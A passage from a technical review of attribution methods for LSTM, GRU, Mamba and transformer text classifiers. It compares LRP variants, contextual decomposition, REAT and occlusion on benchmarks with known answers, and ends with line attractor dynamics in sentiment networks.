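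The second place is the product of a gate and a signal, $z_g z_s$. The derivative with respect to the gate is $z_s$, and multiplying it by $z_g$ assigns the whole product to the gate. The signal receives the whole product too, so in the example above each would get −0.4, for a total of −0.8. Signal-take-all avoids this doubling by treating the gate as a constant. Arras and colleagues consider Ancona and colleagues' results for LRP in recurrent networks inconclusive, because that comparison of attribution methods used plain gradients at products.

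### Splitting the cell state

Another approach starts by writing the LSTM's final cell state as a sum with one term per word, $c_T = \sum_t u_t$. The term $u_t$ is the new content from word $t$ after all later forget gates have reduced it.

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, turn these terms into word scores. Because tanh and the output gate still stand between the cell and the class score, they add the terms in reading order and credit each word with the change it makes:

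$$R_{x_t} = w_c^\top \Big( o_T \odot \Big[ \tanh\Big(\sum_{k \le t} u_k\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{k < t} u_k\Big) \Big] \Big)$$

The scores add up exactly to $w_c^\top h_T$, the class score without its bias. Murdoch and Szlam exponentiate each score, so their word contributions multiply instead of adding, and a factor above 1 supports the class.

They also tried a simpler version that compares $\tanh(c_t)$ with $\tanh(c_{t-1})$, the cell just after and just before the word, and ignores later forgetting. For example, suppose the first word of a two-word text sets a cell entry to 1. At the second word, the forget gate is 0.1 and the word adds 0.5, so the final value is 0.6. The simpler version gives the first word 0.76 and the second −0.22, although only a tenth of the first word's content remains and the second word added to the cell. With the forget gate included, the scores are 0.10 and 0.44.

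To test the scores, Murdoch and Szlam searched for phrases whose words consistently favoured one class and used them as a classifier. The classifier goes down a ranked list of phrases and returns the class of the first one that appears in the text. On Yelp restaurant reviews, phrases from the full method reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for the simple version, 65.0% for gradient scores and 95.3% for the LSTM itself. On short film-review sentences, the simple version was slightly ahead, at 77.4% to 76.2%. The LSTM has more time to forget earlier words in a long review, which probably explains the difference between the two datasets.

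Two words that contribute equally can receive different credit because of their reading order, since tanh flattens out. If each contributes 1 to a cell entry, the first gets $\tanh(1) = 0.76$ and the second gets $\tanh(2) - \tanh(1) = 0.20$. Like signal-take-all LRP, the split also gives a word no credit for changing another word's gates.

### Separating a phrase from its context

A year later, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tackled both problems with contextual decomposition. One picks a word or phrase, and the method runs the LSTM forward while keeping two accounts:

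$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ part comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ part is everything that involves other words. After the last word, the phrase's score for class $c$ is $w_c^\top \beta_T$.

To keep these accounts, the method has to write each gate as a sum of contributions from its inputs. A sigmoid or tanh of a sum isn't a sum, so Murdoch and colleagues average over every order in which the inputs could arrive. For two inputs to a tanh,

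$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2} \big( [\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)] + [\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)] \big)$$

With $y_1 = y_2 = 1$, each input gets 0.48, so equal contributions now receive equal credit. This is the Shapley rule, applied to at most four inputs at a time, which keeps the computation small.

The old content of the cell then becomes a product of two sums:

$$f_t \odot c_{t-1} = \big[ L(W_f \beta_{t-1}) + L(W_f \gamma_{t-1}) + L(U_f x_t) + L(b_f) \big] \odot \big( \beta^c_{t-1} + \gamma^c_{t-1} \big)$$

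Multiplying this out gives eight terms. A term goes to $\beta$ if it involves only the phrase and the bias, and to $\gamma$ if it involves any other word. For example, $L(U_f x_t) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$ goes to $\beta$ while $x_t is a word in the phrase. After the phrase ends, $x_t$ is an outside word, so the same term counts as an interaction and goes to $\gamma$. The new content $i_t \odot g_t$ splits in the same way, except that the product of the two biases goes to $\gamma$ because it involves no word.

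These interaction terms can be used to study negation. The effect of "not" on "bad" is counted in $\gamma$ when the chosen phrase is "bad" and in $\beta$ when it is "not bad". Subtracting the scores of "not" and "bad" from the score of "not bad" therefore gives the interaction between the two words. For example, if "not" scored −0.5, "bad" −2 and "not bad" +1, the interaction would be +3.5. Murdoch and colleagues computed these interactions for labelled film-review phrases and found that they clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative. With leave-one-out scores, the two groups overlapped around zero.

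Contextual decomposition also gave better phrase scores. In "used to be my favorite", it marked "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while gradient × input, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and the earlier cell split did not mark "favorite" as positive. The researchers then collected film reviews in which a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole, and measured from 0 to 1 how well each method's scores separated positive from negative passages. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient × input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. The cell split scored 0 because it gave the negative passages higher scores than the positive ones.

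These results need some caution because people labelled the passages, so plausible scores can do well on the test even if they are not faithful to the network. The LSTM may really have treated a pleasant opening as a sign of the disappointment to come. Arras and colleagues raise a similar objection to comparing phrase scores with human labels or with a linear model, since neither accounts for the rest of the sentence.

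The boundary between the two accounts is also less strict than the definition suggests. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate, because doing so did not improve their results, and that gate depends on every word read so far. The averages inside $L$ also depend on the surrounding words. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) therefore treats the decomposition as an approximation, and lists the division of credit between $\beta$ and the interactions as a further source of error. The decomposition also requires more computation than LRP, since scoring every word takes one forward pass per word, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass in total.

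Because $\beta_T$ is a vector, it can also serve as an embedding of a phrase. Murdoch and colleagues averaged it over all occurrences of each phrase and looked for nearest neighbours. The neighbours of the interaction "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and "not entertaining" was close to "not funny". The neighbours show which phrases the classifier treats as similar.

### REAT and "not dislike"

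Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, wanted phrase scores that work for other recurrent networks as well. Their method, REAT, assumes that every update keeps a fraction $\kappa_t$ of the old hidden state and adds something new. A word's score is the new part, reduced by all later forgetting:

$$R_{x_t} = w_c^\top \Big[ (h_t - \kappa_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \kappa_k \Big]$$

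In a GRU this is exact, because the update gate is such a fraction. An LSTM applies its forget gate to the cell state, not the hidden state, so Du and colleagues ignore the tanh between the two and use $\kappa_t = f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$. This approximation is sometimes poor. For example, with a forget gate of 0.9 and an output gate that rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $\kappa_t$ is 3.6, which is greater than 1 and so can't be a fraction of the earlier state.

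The word scores still add up to the class score without its bias, but this is little evidence of their quality, because it holds for any choice of $\kappa_t$. Each step subtracts $\kappa_t \odot h_{t-1}$ from one word's contribution and adds the same amount to those of the earlier words, so the total doesn't change. For example, setting $\kappa_t = 1$ everywhere gives a naive version that ignores forgetting, and its scores have the same sum.

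For a phrase that runs from word $q$ to word $r$, the score is

$$R_{q:r} = w_c^\top \Big[ \Big(h_r - \prod_{j=q}^{r} \kappa_j \odot h_{q-1}\Big) \odot \prod_{k=r+1}^{T} \kappa_k \Big]$$

Du and colleagues use the sentence "I do not dislike cabin cruisers" to show why phrases should be scored. They argue that a word-level method may correctly mark "dislike" as negative but miss that "not" shifts its polarity, making "not dislike" positive as a whole. REAT gives the phrase its own score.

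However, adding the word scores from $q$ to $r$ cancels the intermediate hidden states and leaves exactly the phrase formula. The REAT score of "not dislike" is therefore always the score of "not" plus the score of "dislike", so the phrase can be positive only if at least one of its words is. "Dislike" can score positive because the network reads it with "not" in its hidden state, so the update at "dislike" includes the effect of the negation. If "not" scored −0.2 and "dislike" +0.5, the phrase would score +0.3. But contextual decomposition measures interaction as the phrase score minus the scores of its parts, which is zero in REAT by construction. REAT scores therefore include the effect of the negation but don't show that the two words produced it together.

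REAT did well in the researchers' own test, which used 142 two-part film reviews joined by "but". They deleted the part with the higher score and measured how far the predicted probability fell. For an LSTM, the average drop was 0.318 with REAT, 0.253 with integrated gradients and 0.207 with the naive version, so taking forgetting into account made a large difference. For a GRU, REAT's lead over gradient × input was much smaller (0.311 to 0.301).

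The researchers also used REAT's scores to examine a mistake. An LSTM classified a review as negative with 99.97% confidence, although the review called an actor "talented and terribly charismatic". REAT gave "terribly" the highest score for that decision. When they replaced it with "very", the LSTM classified the review as positive with 99.53% confidence. Replacing the word confirmed that it mattered, which the score alone could not do.

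### Repairing conservation in Mamba

Mamba replaces the LSTM's cell with a state that it updates linearly:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

If the matrices were fixed, gradient × input would divide the output exactly. But Mamba computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, so that the input can determine what is kept and what is ignored. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from gradient × input, the most basic form of LRP for this network, and found three places where the total relevance changes on its way back.

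One is the activation function SiLU, $y = x \cdot \sigma(x)$. Gradient × input gives

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x} x = \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial y} y + \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial y} \sigma'(x) \, x^2$$

The first term on the right is the relevance that arrived, and the second is an error. At $x = 2$, with a gradient of 1 from above, 1.76 arrives and 2.18 leaves, an increase of 24%. The error occurs because the sigmoid changes with $x$. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues remove the second term by treating the sigmoid as a constant, $y = x \cdot [\sigma(x)]_{\text{cst.}}$.

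The state update has the same problem because $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ also depend on the input. The fix is again to hold them constant at the values they took for this text. The update then becomes linear, and its relevance splits between the old state and the new word in proportion to their contributions.

At the end of each block, Mamba multiplies the output of the state update by a gate that it computes from the input in a separate branch. As in the LSTM, gradient × input doubles the relevance at this product. The researchers hold half of the product constant, which has the same effect as splitting the relevance equally between the two factors.

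The code marks these quantities as constants and runs ordinary gradient × input, which takes one forward and one backward pass in total. On film reviews, the sum of the resulting scores stayed close to the network's output, and the remaining gap came from biases. The sum from plain gradient × input was often far from the output.

To test the rankings, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed words from the most relevant down and from the least relevant up, and measured the area between the two output curves. For a Mamba model with 130 million parameters on film reviews, MambaLRP scored 1.98. A method that reads attention-like weights out of Mamba scored 1.19, integrated gradients 0.86 and plain gradient × input 0.08. MambaLRP also came first on the other three text datasets and for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Switching off one repair at a time showed which mattered most:

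| Version | Score on film reviews |
|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 |
| Without the gate repair | 1.721 |
| Gate held constant instead | 1.577 |
| Without the state-update repair | 0.577 |

Holding the gate constant is the signal-take-all rule. It conserves relevance, but here it did worse than leaving the doubling in place. This may be because an LSTM gate can only let content through or hold it back, whereas Mamba's output gate is a SiLU of a linear layer, so it can be negative or larger than 1 and may carry content itself. MambaLRP does treat $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, and that repair made the largest difference. No single rule is best for all products, and checking conservation is only a first step in choosing one.

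### Work on text since 2025

Pitorro and Treviso (2025) argue in *LaTIM* that MambaLRP does not show how tokens interact within each layer. They rewrite each Mamba layer so that its output at one position is a sum of contributions from the current and earlier tokens. This requires treating the SiLU activation of a sum as the sum of the SiLUs, which is only an approximation. When they retrained a model without this activation, the decomposition became exact and translation quality barely changed.

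They first trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens, where each copied token should depend on its original or a close neighbour. On a measure where 1 is perfect and random scores give about 0.5, LaTIM reached 0.88 and MambaLRP 0.40. They then compared the scores with word alignments in translation from German and French. Among methods that produce one explanation for the entire model, MambaLRP had the lower error in every comparison, for example 0.50 against 0.68 for a version of LaTIM. LaTIM had a still lower error, 0.46, when they used its best single layer.

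These results do not overturn the earlier ones, because both tests measure how well a method matches output tokens to source tokens, while explaining a classifier's decision requires dividing one score among all the words. The model also may not have used the correct alignment. But the copying result shows that a method can rank words well for a classification and still be poor at tracing how information moves from token to token.

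Other recent work applies LRP to transformers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) divides the difference between the score of the wrong token a language model chose and the score of a plausible alternative, the kind of difference Yin and Neubig studied. For a recurrent classifier, LRP could also start from the difference between two class scores.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages LRP scores over all the tokens a model generates and counts only the words of the prompt. It also scores the effect of one token on another token's attribution. These additional scores address the problem of "not dislike", because single-word scores cannot show that one word has changed what another contributes.

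## Which methods find the right words when the answer is known?

Real reviews don't come with a list of the words that a particular network relied on. People can mark the words they find convincing, but the network may have used others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that methods that do well on automatic tests often miss the words that people annotate as evidence.

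Researchers build tasks for which they know the evidence in advance. Even when they know the rule behind the labels, a trained network may have learned a different rule that gives the same answers. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by pairing artificial data with networks whose weights are set by hand. Other researchers train a network as usual and check that it solves the task almost perfectly.

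### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit and only 17 parameters to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each step is a vector with two entries. The numbers that count, $n_a$ and $n_b$, are in the first entry, and the numbers to ignore are in the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \cdots & n_a & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_b & \cdots & 0 \\ n_1 & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_t & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_T \end{pmatrix}$$

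The correct output is $n_a + n_b$ in the addition task and $n_a - n_b$ in the subtraction task. A good attribution should therefore give the first number a score of $n_a$, the second $n_b$ for addition or $-n_b$ for subtraction, and everything else zero. The networks were trained on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested on sequences of 13 or 14. For each task, the researchers kept 50 networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001. About half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached that accuracy.

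The table gives averages over the 50 networks, in percent. The first four columns are correlations between a number and its score, and the last is the share of all relevance assigned to the two numbers that determine the answer.

| Method | Addition, $n_a$ | Addition, $n_b$ | Subtraction, $n_a$ | Subtraction, $n_b$ | Subtraction, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
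| Gradient × input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, equal split | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute | 7.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Four methods are almost perfect on addition, but only two of them remain accurate on subtraction. The proportional and absolute rules did no better than spreading relevance evenly over the 13 or 14 steps, which would put about 15% of it on the two numbers.

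Subtraction is harder than addition because order matters, so the network has to use its gates to treat the second number differently. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are saturated, on the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the method's way of splitting a gate into a sum becomes inaccurate. The method's results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 points for the first number.

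They attribute occlusion's poor results to unfamiliar inputs, because the network always had two relevant numbers during training and its output is unreliable when one is missing. This can't be the whole explanation, since about three quarters of the relevance went to numbers the network should ignore, and blanking one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. The range of the numbers may also matter, because occlusion replaces a number with zero. In the subtraction task, all the numbers lay between 0.5 and 1, so zero was outside the training range. In the addition task, they could be negative or positive, so zero was in the middle of the range.

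The test was easier for gradient × input than it appears from the table. If a network computes $n_a - n_b$ accurately, its slope is close to +1 for the first number and −1 for the second, so multiplying by the inputs gives approximately $n_a$ and $-n_b$. The task does not test the method's main weakness, which is its behavior when the output flattens out.

### Removing words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues then compared the same methods on text, using a bidirectional LSTM that sorts sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into five classes. They took 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words and removed one, two or three words from each. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they removed the words with the highest scores for the true class first, which should lower accuracy. If it had misclassified the sentence, they removed the words with the lowest scores first,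 which should raise accuracy.

They put the results on a scale where random removal is 0 and removal by occlusion, measured as a change in probability, is 100:

$$100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy. For example, if random removal lowers accuracy by 5 points and occlusion lowers it by 45, a method that lowers it by 25 scores 50.

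| Method | Correct sentences, highest first | Misclassified sentences, lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

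The test favours occlusion because occlusion ranks words by nearly the same operation that the test performs. That makes occlusion a useful reference, but its score of 100 is not the maximum, since a method that identified two redundant words and ranked both highly could score more. Signal-take-all LRP almost matches occlusion on the correctly classified sentences, even though it never removes a word.

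Gradient × input passed subtraction in the arithmetic test but reaches only 66 here, while contextual decomposition failed subtraction and reaches 92. The results differ partly because the arithmetic test requires scores of the right size at every step, whereas word removal depends only on which three words rank first or last. The sentiment network is also larger and less linear, so its gradient at one point is a less reliable measure of what a word contributes.

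Arras and colleagues used signal-take-all LRP, the only method that did well in both tests, to study how the sentiment network combines words. They had found that in negated phrases such as "not good", the negation counts towards "negative" and the positive word against it. An intensifier's score instead has the same sign as that of the word it strengthens. In phrases like "very good" that the network classed as very positive, the intensifier scored +1.1 on average and the positive word +4.5. For phrases like "very bad", the scores towards "very negative" were +0.8 and +4.3. In phrases like "not very good", the negation, intensifier and positive word scored +2.7, −0.3 and −2.0 towards "negative".

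"Very" gets a low score because LRP divides the whole score for "very positive", and "good" contributes to that score even on its own. Explaining the difference between the "positive" and "very positive" scores would better show the effect of "very", which moves the phrase from the first class to the second. The averages also leave out most of the phrases the researchers built, because only 29% of the intensified positive words and 24% of the intensified negative ones reached the stronger class.

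### Hybrid documents and verbs

Removing words breaks sentences, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect damaged grammar. Poerner and colleagues designed two tests that keep sentences intact. For the first, they shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify the resulting hybrid documents. If the network labels a hybrid "electronics", the word that a method scores highest should come from a post about electronics. They used newsgroup posts on 20 topics and Yelp reviews, both positive and negative, and discarded hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the ten sentences.

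The second test uses grammar. A network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. After "the children with the telescope", the verb has to be plural because of "children", even though "telescope" is closer. When the network predicts correctly, the subject should have the highest score.

Poerner and colleagues ran these tests on several kinds of network. For the LSTMs, the table shows how often each method's top word was a correct one.

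| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gradient × input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
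| Gradient norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

DeepLIFT resembles LRP but passes back the difference between the network's output on the text and its output on a baseline. Murdoch and Szlam's cell decomposition splits the LSTM's cell state. Poerner and colleagues introduced LIMSSE, which runs the network on random substrings of up to six words and fits a linear model to the results. The gradient norm ranks words exactly as the squared gradient does.

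The Yelp column separates the methods poorly, because there are only two classes and a random word is right 70% of the time. The other two columns are more informative. LIMSSE is best on newsgroup posts, where a few words can identify the topic. In the agreement test, its short substrings often leave out a subject that is far from the verb, and its score of 0.67 is barely above the 0.66 from always choosing the word just before the verb.

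Occlusion has a similar trade-off. Several sentences in a hybrid may support the same class, so removing one word may change little, and a window of seven words works better. But the wider window makes it harder to single out the subject of a verb, and the score on that task falls from 0.86 to 0.63. LRP and DeepLIFT need no window and do well on both tasks. Cell decomposition is just as good for LSTMs but less reliable for other networks. With a GRU on Yelp hybrids, it scored 0.79 and LRP scored 0.92. Poerner and colleagues therefore recommend LRP and DeepLIFT for all the architectures they tested.

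They also tested the methods on cases where the network predicted the wrong verb form, since people often want errors explained. Here the top word should be a noun with the same number, singular or plural, as the verb form the network predicted. For the LSTM, this was true 57% of the time with cell decomposition and 52% with LRP, but only 19% with the gradient norm.

The answers in these tests are not perfect. A positive review can contain a complaint, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable sign of a plural verb even though it is not the subject. Poerner and colleagues argue that such exceptions make the absolute scores less reliable, but that the scores can still be used to compare methods.

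### Two networks with the same answers

Arras and colleagues call their arithmetic test "necessary (though not sufficient)" for trusting a method on harder tasks. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) shows how much a simple test can miss. Hao set the weights of several LSTMs by hand and therefore knows both each network's answer and how the network reaches it.

In one task, the network reads a string of letters and decides whether it contains "a" followed at any distance by "b", or one of three similar pairs. Hao built two LSTMs for it. One uses its cell state as a set of counters. The other clears its cell state at every step and imitates a finite automaton, which moves from state to state with each letter. Both always give the right answer.

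The methods nevertheless gave very different scores for the two networks. With the counting network, LRP credited the "b" in "acb" but not the "a", because the "a" doesn't itself raise the counters that determine the output. Occlusion and gradient × input credited both letters. But in "aacb" they gave both "a"s a score of zero, since either one is enough. With the automaton, LRP and gradient × input credited only the last letter of the string.

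Hao then deleted the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no pair was left. An optimal choice of letters removed 43% of a string on average, and a random choice removed 96%.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
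| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |

Most methods were thus useful for one network and no better than chance for the other, though both networks give the same answer to every string. The LSTMs that Arras and colleagues trained to add numbers probably resemble the counting network, since one cell has to accumulate a total. A method's success on that task is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a network that switches between states, and one usually doesn't know in advance which kind of network training has produced.

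LRP also failed in a simpler case, a network that checks whether a string has more "a"s than "b"s. Each "a" raises the cell by a fixed amount and each "b" lowers it by the same amount, so the cell returns to zero after equal numbers of both. LRP assigns relevance in proportion to the cell's content, so the letters up to that point receive none. Hao tested whether this depends on gates that are almost exactly 1. With gates at 0.999, LRP gave no relevance to such a prefix in 22% of strings. At 0.982 this fell to 0.2%, but the network's accuracy had dropped to 90%. Trained networks may have less extreme gates than hand-built ones, so we can't tell from these results how often LRP would fail this way on them.

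### Planted words

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) combines artificial tasks with real text by adding invented words to film reviews and online comments and making the label depend on those words. In the simplest version, one invented word determines the label. In another, the word counts only if a second invented word is also present, and in a third, the label depends on the order of two words.

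They then trained networks on a mixture of original and altered texts. The trained LSTMs classified at least 99.8% of new altered texts correctly, so they had learned the shortcut. Networks trained only on the original texts classified 50% of them correctly, so nothing else in the altered texts indicated the label.

The table shows results on long film reviews for an LSTM and for BERT, a transformer. Each score is the share of planted words among the top-ranked words. When two words are planted, a score of 0.5 can mean that a method usually found one and missed the other. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on copies of the text with random words masked.

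| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

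For the LSTM, gradient × input fell from a perfect 1.00 with one planted word to 0.35 when that word had to appear with a second one. The gradient norm, one of the weakest methods in the earlier LSTM tests, was the best for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. They did not test LRP, occlusion or contextual decomposition, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the top of the earlier ranking.

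### Does the ranking hold for newer networks?

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, repeated the agreement test on six transformers from the BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. They explained the difference between the scores of the two verb forms and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. These are the results for the smaller model of each family:

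| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit is a decomposition method for transformers. AttnLRP splits relevance equally at products, a rule that failed both the arithmetic and the word-removal tests on LSTMs. AttnLRP nevertheless beats signal-take-all LRP on BERT and Llama 3, though not on GPT-2. The larger models show the same pattern, and the researchers could not explain why the families differ. LRP beats gradient × input on all six transformers, but the best rule for products depends on the network.

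The answers a benchmark treats as correct can be wrong. A 2023 benchmark for subject-verb agreement treated the first subject in a sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to another verb. On that benchmark, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 for the small GPT-2 model on a measure of how high the correct word ranks. Arras and colleagues measured 0.81 with the right subjects in their 2025 study.

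*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) planted trigger rules in 86 cases for transformers that return class probabilities in a single pass. When either of two triggers was enough, Shapley scores based on probabilities recovered the interaction between them in 57% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, while scores based on log-odds recovered it in 89% to 100%. With one trigger present, the probability is already near its maximum, so the second hardly changes it, but the log-odds can still rise. However, occlusion did better with probabilities than with raw class scores on misclassified film reviews, so neither scale is always preferable.

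A method's accuracy can also depend on whether a change adds or removes evidence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used pairs of inputs that differ by a known edit to test whether Shapley-based scores could identify the affected features inside a model. The scores reached 0.79 when the edit added evidence but only 0.52 when it removed evidence, where 0.5 is chance.

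Newer comparisons such as *DeepFaith* (2025) still include LSTMs, in this case classifiers of film reviews and news. But *DeepFaith* measures faithfulness by changing the input, without known answers, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that such criteria can rank the same explanations differently. For an ordinary LSTM classifier, the evidence still favours signal-take-all LRP as a first choice, with occlusion as a check. Planting a word in a network's training data would test that choice on that network, provided the planted cue is as complicated as the ones the network might really use.

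## How does each word move the network's hidden state?

Most attribution methods that worked on Hao's counting LSTM failed on the one that switched between states. Tracking how each word in a text moves the hidden state can show whether a trained network counts or switches between states. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tracked this for sentiment classifiers in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* and found that the classifiers mostly count.

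Four kinds of network learned to separate positive from negative texts: LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and update-gate networks, which have a lighter design with a single gate. Each was trained on three datasets: Yelp reviews, IMDb film reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

### Where the state stands still

A hidden state $h^*$ is a fixed point if the network leaves it unchanged when a zero vector takes the place of the next word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also accept states that barely change:

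$$h^* \approx F(h^*, 0)$$

To find these points, they measured how far a state moves in one step without input,

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N} \lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert_2^2$$

where $N$ is the number of entries in the state. They started from states that the network had visited while reading and adjusted each one until $q$ fell below $10^{-8}$. This gave about 500 fixed points per architecture. A zero vector is a reasonable stand-in for an uninformative word here, because the average word embedding was almost zero and using it instead did not change the results.

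The fixed points lay nearly on a straight line, which pointed in the same direction as the weights of the output layer. When the researchers started the network from a state it had visited and gave it no words, it came to rest within a few steps. This arrangement is called a line attractor, and the state's position along it records the verdict so far. "Delicious" pushes the state towards one end and "mediocre" towards the other, while neutral words hardly move it.

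The hidden states also stay near the line. In an LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of their variance over 1,000 test reviews. Before training, the states spread over many more directions.

### From one word to the final state

Near a fixed point, a first-order approximation can replace the network's update:

$$\Delta h_t = J_{\text{rec}} \, \Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}} \, x_t$$

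Here $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$ is the distance from the fixed point. The matrix $J_{\text{rec}}$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and $J_{\text{inp}}$ those with respect to the word embedding. If the text starts at $h^*$, substituting each step into the next gives

$$\Delta h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (J_{\text{rec}})^{T-t} J_{\text{inp}} \, x_t$$

A word with $k$ words after it therefore contributes $(J_{\text{rec}})^k J_{\text{inp}} x_t$ to the final state. Because the two matrices are the same at every step, unlike the gates in the exact sum for an LSTM's cell state, each word's contribution does not depend on which other words appear.

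The power of the matrix is easier to understand after an eigendecomposition, $J_{\text{rec}} = R \Lambda L$ with $L = R^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues $\lambda_a$. Since $LR$ is the identity, the inner factors cancel in repeated products and $(J_{\text{rec}})^k = R \Lambda^k L$. Writing $r_a$ for the columns of $R$ and $\ell_a^\top$ for the rows of $L$, we get

$$(J_{\text{rec}})^k J_{\text{inp}} \, x_t = \sum_{a=1}^{N} \lambda_a^k \, r_a \, (\ell_a^\top J_{\text{inp}} \, x_t)$$

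Each term is one mode of the network. The number in brackets is how much the word adds to that mode, $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction left after $k$ more words, and $r_a$ is the direction in which the mode moves the state.

To express an eigenvalue as a memory span, set $|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau}$ and solve for $\tau$:

$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

After $\tau$ words, a decaying mode shrinks to about 37% of its original size. For $\lambda = 0.99$, $\tau$ is about 99.5 words, and 17% of a word's effect remains after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. For $\lambda = 0.9$, $\tau$ is 9.5 words, and practically nothing remains after the same 175 words.

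In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the rest had shorter ones. A time constant of 1,000 corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.999, which preserves 84% of a word's effect over an average review. Only a few modes can therefore carry evidence from the beginning of a review to the end.

### A valence for every word

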